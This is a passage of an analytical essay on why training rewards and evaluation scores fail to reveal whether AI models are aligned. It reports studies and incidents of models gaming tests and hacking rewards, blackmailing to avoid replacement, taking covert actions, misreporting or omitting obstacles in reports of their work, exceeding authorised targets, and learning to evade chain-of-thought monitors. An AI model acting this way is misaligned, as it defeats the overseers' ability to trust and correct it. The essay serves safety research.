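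Redwood Research expects real systems to have mixtures of these motivations and says it is far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise. The analysis is mostly theoretical, and a list of possible aims doesn't show how probable any of them is. Its strongest point is that these systems would be hard to tell apart by their training rewards, so arguments for expecting one over another need some other basis. For example, a schemer needs an extra reasoning step, that behaving well now will serve its aims later. This step doesn't increase its reward in training, so it might fade.

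### The same reward with a different lesson

Anthropic published direct evidence in November 2025 that one reward can teach different things. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models on coding tasks that the models could exploit to earn reward without doing the intended work. As the models learned to do this, they also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to those tasks.

The researchers then repeated the training with one change, telling the model in its instructions that exploiting the tasks was acceptable. The model still exploited them and still got the reward, but it showed much less of the wider misbehaviour. This technique is called *inoculation prompting*.

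The rewarded conduct was much the same in the two versions, but the model had reason to understand it differently in each. A plausible explanation is that when a model exploits a task against its developers' evident wishes, reward reinforces its disregard for those wishes along with the exploit, whereas when it has permission, the same reward reinforces doing something it was allowed to do. This fits Turner's account of what reward strengthens, but the behaviour alone doesn't prove that this happened inside the network.

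Inoculation may also narrow the lesson without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied models that imitated examples of bad behaviour instead of learning from reward. They trained GPT-4.1 to write insecure code for users who requested it for teaching. Afterwards, the model gave almost no harmful answers to ordinary questions, but when the questions came with a note that the answers were for a class, 7.1% of its answers were harmful on average. Models trained on secure code showed almost no such effect.

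In another experiment, 20% of the recipes in the training data contained poison, and all of those were for fish. The resulting version of GPT-4o gave no harmful answers to the standard questions, including one from a user bored on a road trip. When the user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were harmful. Like the pupil who was right up to 1000, the model had learned a rule with an exception, and questions unrelated to fish couldn't reveal it.

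These experiments only partly resemble reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. To mimic this more closely, Dubiński and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly, then trained it on its own wrong answers. When they later repeated the instruction and asked about other things, 11.6% of its answers were harmful, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's wrong answers. Slightly different instructions produced no harmful answers in the model trained on its own answers. Inoculation therefore seems worth using, as long as developers don't assume it has removed the problem.

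### Why the intended rule often wins

Any finite set of examples fits infinitely many rules, but that alone doesn't show that learning from examples must fail. Children learn to add, and almost everyone who hears "+2" writes 1002 after 1000. Among the rules that fit, learners favor those they find easier, and teaching works because pupils and teachers find the same ones easy.

Something similar may hold for language models. Before they receive any rewards, they learn from a vast amount of human writing, in which a request to fix a bug normally leads to a working program. They have therefore already learned the pattern "do what the user asked", and a modest number of rewards may be enough to select it. A reader commenting on *Some of my disagreements with List of Lethalities* goes further, arguing that people learn most of their values through language and that written language reflects our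 ideals better than our conduct does. The commenter concludes that developers should build on the moral concepts a model has already learned from text.

Good evidence supports the moderate version of this view. InstructGPT sometimes followed instructions in languages other than English, and answered questions about code, although such requests were very rare in its training on human feedback. A rule like "follow instructions only in English" would have fitted that training almost as well. Coding assistants also fix many bugs that no training test covered, which would be hard to explain if they had usually learned something unrelated to fixing bugs.

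Turner adds a reason why a good rule might last once a system has learned it. If a system came to care about bananas early in training and understood its situation, it would try to steer later training so that it kept caring about them. He calls this a reasonably strong case but not an airtight one, and the same steering would preserve a bad rule as well as a good one.

However, models also learn from writing about tests, marks and examiners, so "satisfy the grader" is a familiar pattern too. Better examples don't work against this wrong rule as they did against "go right". Moving the coin made "go right" lose reward, but "satisfy the grader" earns more reward than "do what the user wanted" whenever the two call for different actions, because the grader gives the reward.

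Human raters have this effect as well. In item 20 of his list, which *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* discusses, Yudkowsky points out that raters' errors are regular and predictable, so a system can learn them. If raters judge 97 of 100 answers correctly and prefer a false answer in the other three cases, they will approve of an assistant that always tells the truth 97 times and one that tells them whatever they believe 100 times.

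Three cases in a hundred may be too few to matter. If the assistant learns to tell the truth before it learns to predict its raters, it already gets nearly all the available reward, so there is little left to push it towards predicting them instead. Finding out how often training goes that way would take experiments like those on o3, and the answer probably changes as models get better at predicting who is judging them. Finding and correcting the three mistaken ratings removes the advantage of flattery on those questions, whereas adding a million more answers rated by the same people would leave it at three in a hundred.

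## What a good evaluation score shows

Training rewards don't show which rule a system has learned, so developers also test the finished system. The meaning of its score depends on what the testers count as a pass, and we can't tell from the score whether they chose well.

### One model, three results

In June 2026, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks (METR, 2026). METR usually reports a *50% time horizon*. A horizon of two hours means the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

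METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. On one task, the model's trial submissions included code that revealed the hidden tests. On another, the model extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depends heavily on how METR counts the runs in which it cheated.

| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
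|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (runs left out) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The model's behavior is the same whether the cheating runs are counted as failures, counted as successes, or left out. If completing a task means solving it by permitted means, these runs are failures, although the model might have solved some of the tasks without cheating if it had tried. Counting them as successes measures how often the model can pass by any means. Leaving them out removes all the data for several long tasks that strongly affect the estimate, so it is not a neutral compromise.

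METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded from other test results and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

### Tests that fail correct work

Cheating lets a system pass without meeting the standard, but a bad test can also fail a system that meets it. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. For each problem, the model gets a description of a bug and the code from before the fix, and it succeeds if its changes pass a set of hidden tests.

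OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found that 59.4% of the problems had serious faults in their tests or descriptions.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the problem description, so a correct fix that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide. For example, one problem's description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also checked for two others.

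OpenAI chose the 138 problems because a model had trouble with them, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to all 500. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, about 16% of the full set. If nobody could pass those 82 without inside knowledge, even a perfect programmer would score at most about 84%, and a score of 95% would suggest that the model had seen the answers.

OpenAI did find signs of this. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had identified as almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting that the description didn't mention, and the model recalled it from a later version of the software. Every leading model OpenAI examined could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. The company has stopped reporting scores on this set.

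*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, describes high scores as "not self-interpreting". One study it cites found that on 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks, the best systems' scores were too close for small differences to mean much. Another reviewed 445 articles about benchmarks and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

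### How far to trust the grader

When no program can check the work, the score depends on a grader, which is often another language model. A common check is whether two graders agree, but graders can agree often by chance. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases on which they agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Suppose two grading models each pass 90% of the coding assistant's fixes. If they did so at random, they would still agree on 82% of them. An agreement of 91% therefore gives a kappa of only 0.5.

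In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) examined 55 papers on evaluating AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps. Twenty-six reported no measure of agreement that corrects for chance. The sample deliberately included papers with known faults, so we can't infer that nearly half of all such papers have this one. Caban also tried to estimate the validity of the grading in several widely used agent tests, but couldn't for any of them. Most used a single fixed rule, with no second grader for comparison. Only one relied partly on a grading model, and nobody had published a comparison of its grading with that of humans.

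Two graders can also agree and both be wrong, for instance if both read only the coding assistant's closing report. According to a study that Caban cites, agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks in one test, and some grading models made arithmetic mistakes. A grader that makes such mistakes would judge discounted invoices poorly, even if it agreed closely with another grader.

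Caban proposes that faults at different stages of an evaluation multiply. If poorly chosen tasks lose 30% of the valid information, unrealistic simulated users lose 20% and bad grading loses 25%, then at most

$$0.70 \times 0.80 \times 0.75 = 0.42$$

of it remains. Caban presents this as a rough guide, not a theorem, and it assumes that the losses are independent. It does show why a reliable grader can't rescue an evaluation built on the wrong tasks.

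### When only noticed violations count

Better tests and graders would not establish how a system behaves when nobody is testing it. Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026), in *Norms at a Price*, argue that training can't distinguish a system that always complies with a norm from one that complies only when someone would notice a violation. The expanded version, *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (Baum, Binkytė and colleagues, 2026), lays out the argument premise by premise.

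Their example is an email agent that negotiates a deal and must never disclose the private content of the messages it handles. One policy never discloses anything. The other discloses private content when this would help to close the deal and nobody would notice. A *scored episode* is a stretch of behaviour whose record feeds back into training, evaluation or a decision to deploy. In simplified wording, the premises are:

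1. Training makes a policy more likely the more reward it earns, and gives reward only for behaviour in scored episodes.
2. A reward can teach a norm only as a price, meaning a cost of breaking the norm that the system weighs against what it would gain.
3. Training charges this price only for violations that the scoring process notices.
4. Training also rewards finishing the task, and in some scored episodes only an unnoticed violation will finish it.
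5. Deployed agents act mostly in unscored episodes, can tell and influence whether anyone would notice a violation, and sometimes stand to gain more than the price they have learned.
6. For some norms, such as keeping confidences, no gain for the task should justify a violation.
7. To rely on a system to keep such norms, we need evidence of what it does when nobody would notice a violation, and at present we have none.

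The two policies differ as follows.

| Episode | Policy that always complies | Policy that complies only where noticed | What training registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored, and a disclosure would be noticed | Discloses nothing | Discloses nothing | No difference |
| Scored, but a disclosure would be missed | Discloses nothing, and the deal stays stalled | Discloses, and closes the deal | More reward for disclosing |
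| Unscored | Discloses nothing | Discloses when it pays | Nothing |

A simple version of the training reward shows why. For each scored episode $e$, let $s(e)$ be 1 if the deal closes, $v(e)$ be 1 if the agent discloses something private, and $\nu(e)$ be 1 if the scoring would notice a disclosure. If $g$ is the reward for closing a deal and $c$ is the price of a disclosure, the total is

$$\sum_{e\ \text{scored}} \big[\, g\,s(e) - c\,v(e)\,\nu(e) \,\big]$$

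The second term is zero for both policies, because one never discloses and the other discloses only where $\nu(e) = 0$. If an unnoticed disclosure closes a deal, the first term is larger for the policy that discloses.

Suppose that in 100 scored negotiations, 90 close without a disclosure and ten stall unless the agent discloses something. Reviewers would notice the disclosure in six of those ten. If each closed deal earns $g = 1$ and each noticed disclosure loses $c = 5$, an agent that never discloses earns 90, and one that discloses in all ten earns 70. An agent that discloses only in the four cases reviewers would miss earns 94, so training favors disclosing when reviewers won't notice.

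Baum and colleagues claim that training favours policies of complying only where noticed, and that no one can tell from a training record whether a system has such a policy. They don't claim that every trained system has one, or that a system needs a secret goal of its own to have one.

They conclude that developers should make it impossible for the agent to violate norms that no gain should outweigh. The email agent could write ordinary emails freely, while a gate outside the model held every message to an unauthorised recipient until a person approved it. That person could allow exceptions, such as a warning about a threat to someone's safety. The gate works the same way whether or not anyone is watching, so developers can learn how it behaves by testing it. But it wouldn't stop the agent from paraphrasing a secret in an email to an authorised recipient.

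### Whether reward teaches only prices

The most doubtful premise is that reward can teach a norm only as a penalty to be weighed against the benefits of breaking it. Training may penalize violations without the system learning to weigh the penalty. An email agent that never considers disclosure gets the same reward as one that considers it and decides that the risk is too high. If reward mainly strengthens the routines that produce rewarded actions, as Alex Turner argues, either habit could result.

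Baum and colleagues accept that something like a firm constraint might form inside the network. Their premise is about what the training objective encodes, so we can't conclude that a trained agent will break a norm whenever the gain is large enough. We can conclude only that an agent will do so if it learned to weigh a penalty for breaking the norm against the gain.

In experiments that Baum and colleagues cite, researchers placed sixteen leading models in simulated companies where blackmail or leaking documents was the only way to avoid replacement or reach a goal. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed someone in 96% of runs. The models' reasoning included statements that this was wrong, and explicit instructions against it made the behaviour less common but didn't eliminate it. These rates don't show how often models would do this in ordinary use, because the researchers left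 the models no harmless way to succeed.

Another reply is that models learn norms from more than rewards. In supervised training, they imitate demonstrations and learn from documents, neither of which penalizes violations. Baum and colleagues grant this, but say that such material contains no record of what the model does unnoticed. Later Claude models reportedly scored zero on the blackmail test after training on documents about their principles and on stories of AI behaving ethically, but in Baum and colleagues' view, this shows only how the models behave where a violation would be noticed.

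The text used in supervised training does cover unnoticed conduct, since a story can be about a clerk who keeps a secret even though nobody would have traced a leak to him. A model trained on that story might learn to act as the clerk does, or it might equally learn only to write good stories about clerks. Supervised training therefore weakens the case that training as a whole favours compliance only where someone would notice, but it isn't evidence of how the model itself behaves when nobody would notice.

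### Whether the simpler rule wins

"Never disclose" is a simpler rule than "never disclose unless nobody would notice", and models often learn simple rules more readily. In their earlier paper, Baum and colleagues take no side on whether this helps. But models can already recognise tests to some extent, so the second rule may require little extra learning. In one study they cite, the best model, given one record of a test and one of real use, would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

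The later paper adds that simplicity matters mainly when two rules earn about the same reward, and that the rule with the exception earns more, 94 instead of 90 in the example. That difference depends on an unnoticed disclosure being the only way to close four deals in every hundred. If only one deal in ten thousand required it, the extra reward would be tiny and simplicity might well decide which rule the agent learns. Training also can't reinforce an unnoticed disclosure until the agent tries one.

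Such episodes may be common in training on difficult tasks. ImpossibleBench gave models coding tasks whose tests contradicted the written instructions, so a model could pass only by breaking the instructions. Leading models often did, and stronger models generally did so more often.

Developers can shrink the advantage of complying only where noticed by rewarding an agent for stopping and handing the decision back. Suppose an honest report that a deal can't close without a disclosure earns 0.8. The agent that always complies then earns 98, and the one that complies only where noticed earns 98.8. Raising the reward for the report to 1 removes the difference, but then the agent has no incentive to try hard at difficult negotiations. Baum and colleagues say that this balance affects how strongly training favours the wrong policy but doesn't make it favour the right one.

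### Observing what nobody would notice

Developers can give a model a hidden test to try to find out how it behaves when unobserved. According to Baum and colleagues, a model that misbehaves in such a test shows that its compliance depends on being watched. Good behaviour counts in its favour only if the model couldn't tell that it was being tested, and no test can check that assumption. They also point out that no experiment can sample unnoticed violations, because recording a violation means noticing it.

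This seems too strong. The agent's behaviour depends on the information it has at the time, not on what reviewers find out later. Suppose a developer stores all of the email agent's conversations and chooses 1,000 at random after they have ended, so that nothing set them apart while the agent was acting. If careful reviewers find no disclosures, the developer can be about 95% confident that the rate of recognisable disclosures is below 0.3%. The possibility of later review may be the only reason the agent behaves well, but the estimate still holds for as long as the reviews continue.

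The later paper discusses random checks as a way to train agents, but objects that the agent would still weigh the penalty for breaking a norm against the gain. If reviewers read 1% of conversations, a violation worth 1 to the agent has a negative expected value only when the penalty exceeds 100. This is a fair objection to relying on random checks as a deterrent, but it doesn't make them poor evidence. They can still miss violations, because reviewers may not recognise a cleverly worded disclosure in a conversation they read.

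Evidence from a model's internals could help close this gap. Researchers can train a detector to recognise internal activity that accompanies deception or awareness of being tested. Baum and colleagues warn that a detector trained on misbehaviour people have observed may miss kinds they haven't seen. Researchers can instead build a model with a known hidden fault and check that the detector finds it, but they have to assume that faults nobody planted look similar inside the network.

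That assumption makes the evidence uncertain but not worthless. Baum and colleagues want more than a high probability of compliance for norms such as confidentiality, and the evidence from internals does not yet meet that standard. A business deciding whether to let an assistant edit its invoicing program might reasonably accept weaker evidence.

### Whether the argument applies to people

Employers can't observe everything their employees do either, yet they trust them with secrets. Baum and colleagues answer that the threat of punishment backs this trust, whereas a trained policy has no lasting interests that punishment could affect. But employers can punish only the breaches they discover, so the threat of punishment doesn't explain why we trust people to keep secrets when nobody would find out about a breach.

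Parents and teachers, too, can reward and punish only the behavior they notice, and some children grow up to be adults who won't betray a confidence no matter what they are offered. If reward and punishment could teach only what a person stands to gain or lose by an act, these adults must have learned to keep confidences in some other way, perhaps from explanation and example. Models trained on human writing may learn from explanation and example too.

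We still have better evidence about people than about models. Each of us knows from our own case that someone can keep a promise unwatched, and other people resemble us closely. We also learn something from letters and court records about how people behaved when they expected never to be found out. We have little evidence of this kind about a model released last month. The comparison with people therefore weakens the claim about prices, but most of the problem of evidence remains.

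### Fewer covert actions, or more awareness of tests

In 2025, Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about written principles against *covert actions*, such as secretly breaking a rule. According to Baum and colleagues, the rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% across 26 evaluations unlike those used in training. A few serious failures remained.

Over the same training, the share of cases in which the model said it might be in a test rose from 2.3% to 4.5%. Schoen and colleagues also reported causal evidence that a model takes fewer covert actions when it is aware of being tested and more when it is unaware. So part of the improvement may have come from the model recognising tests more often.

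The rise in stated test awareness is too small to explain the whole fall in covert actions. Stated awareness rose by 2.2 percentage points, while covert actions fell by 12.6. If the two figures describe comparable runs, the rise could explain only 2.2 points of the fall, even if every additional run in which the model mentioned a test would otherwise have included a covert action. The rest came either from better behaviour or from awareness that the model didn't express, and these figures can't distinguish between the two.

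Awareness can also increase without any training in honesty. It rose from 2% to over 20% in a separate training run aimed only at capabilities. Baum and colleagues propose presuming that gains in compliance are gains in recognising tests until someone rules this out. Given the arithmetic above, it seems fairer to leave the cause open, especially as they also cite work in which recognising a test rarely changed a model's behaviour, and the changes went in different directions.

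### Why a failure tells us more than a pass

One genuine disclosure refutes the claim that an email agent never discloses private messages, but no number of tests without a disclosure proves it.

Suppose a developer thinks it 80% likely that her agent always complies and 20% likely that it complies only where it expects someone to notice. An agent of the second kind recognises 90% of tests and discloses in the rest. If her agent passes one test, the probability that it always complies becomes

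$$\frac{0.8}{0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.9} \approx 0.82$$

If the agent discloses something, the probability drops to zero. If the agent had an independent 90% chance of recognising each test, ten passes would raise the probability to 92%. But if all ten tests share a feature that reveals they are tests, such as invented company names, ten passes provide no more evidence than one.

Failures also need checking, because a flawed test can cause them, as the SWE-bench audit shows. In one simulated evaluation that Baum and colleagues cite, models attacked forbidden targets only after reasoning that the targets were simulated. A single failure doesn't show how common such failures are.

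In September 2026 OpenAI abandoned the October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra because of failures in internal tests. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had got better at complex tasks but worse at staying within users' limits. It sometimes continued without asking permission, used outside tools when this could be unsafe, or reported its actions inaccurately. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that it did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which the reports did not name.

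OpenAI could reach this decision without testing every possible situation, because once a model has misreported its work in a fair test, users can no longer assume its reports are true. Outsiders can't judge how serious the failures were without knowing which tests they came from. Digital Trends also reports that the model had become less likely to stop before finishing a task, and that OpenAI finds it hard to encourage persistence while keeping a model within its permissions. This fits the claim that rewarding task completion can weaken compliance, though OpenAI had yet to investigate what caused the decline.

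The predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had passed a test of much the same standard. OpenAI built the test after agents in one of its evaluations broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether the model goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, which shows that the test can detect the fault. GPT-6 Astra did so in none, which is evidence about its behaviour in situations like these. But the next version had trouble with permissions, so we can't assume that a pass for one version holds for another.

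OpenAI released another version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). It performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, according to the company's safety document, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. But the new model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, and it showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated. OpenAI says it is investigating the omissions, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

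Such an omission can matter as much as a false statement. If the coding assistant reports that it corrected the discount calculation but doesn't mention that it couldn't run the tests, its user may send out wrong bills.

thezvi takes the similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects evaluations to become more misleading over time. The results don't establish that much. If an agent that complies only where noticed recognised 99% of tests instead of 90%, one pass would raise the developer's 80% to barely more than 80%. The same score would be weaker evidence, but the model's behaviour in ordinary use might not have changed at all.

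### Keeping a test out of training

A student who has seen an exam's answers may get a high mark without knowing the subject. A test of an AI system likewise loses value if its problems get into the training data, as happened with SWE-bench Verified, or if its score becomes part of the reward.

An evaluation score can also become less informative about alignment without the model training on the evaluation. OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra through an alignment evaluation that could block its internal use. This is a sensible precaution, but if developers respond to a failure by trying new versions until one passes, they select for passing the evaluation, and the version they end up with may not be aligned.

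Suppose a developer trains twenty versions of the coding assistant, and each gives a false report in 5% of cases. She tests each version on 100 cases and releases the one with the fewest false reports. There is about a 53% chance that the released version gave at most one false report in its test, which would suggest a rate of 1% or less instead of the true 5%. She can get a fair estimate by testing that version on 100 new cases.

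Developers can protect other sources of evidence in the same way. Many language models write a *chain of thought*, text in which they work through a problem before they answer. If the coding assistant writes "I'll copy the three expected totals into the program", a developer who reads this can catch the trick. If the grader that sets the reward also reads it and lowers the assistant's score, the assistant may learn to fix the bug properly, or it may learn to copy the totals without saying so in its chain of thought. Experiments have found that models trained against a monitor can learn to evade it.

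METR says that OpenAI does not train against the chain of thought, which reduces the pressure on a model to conceal its intentions. One way to avoid such training is to show automated graders only the finished work. That removes the direct pressure, but the same network writes the chain of thought and the final report, so training on the report could still change the chain of thought.

METR found the visible faults of GPT-5.6 Sol somewhat reassuring. OpenAI had detected them and shared internal incidents with METR, which suggests that OpenAI would also detect worse behaviour. If future models showed far fewer faults, METR might become more worried, because the models might have learned to hide them.

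A fall in visible faults can be good or bad news, depending on its cause. If developers never trained against the chain of thought and careful readers still found fewer faults in it, the model has probably improved. If developers penalised every suspicious sentence, the same fall is much weaker evidence of improvement. METR says that outsiders can't tell which has happened from ordinary pre-release tests and would need deep access to the company's internal systems. METR's own evaluation also had limits, since OpenAI reviewed the report before publication and could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information, although METR says that the review changed none of its conclusions.

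Developers who keep a test out of training can't use its cases to correct the faults it reveals. If the coding assistant gives false reports in 12 of 100 test cases, the developer can instead write new training tasks about honest reporting and repeat the test. If the number falls to two, the assistant has probably learned something that extends beyond the new tasks, because it never received a reward for its answers to the test.
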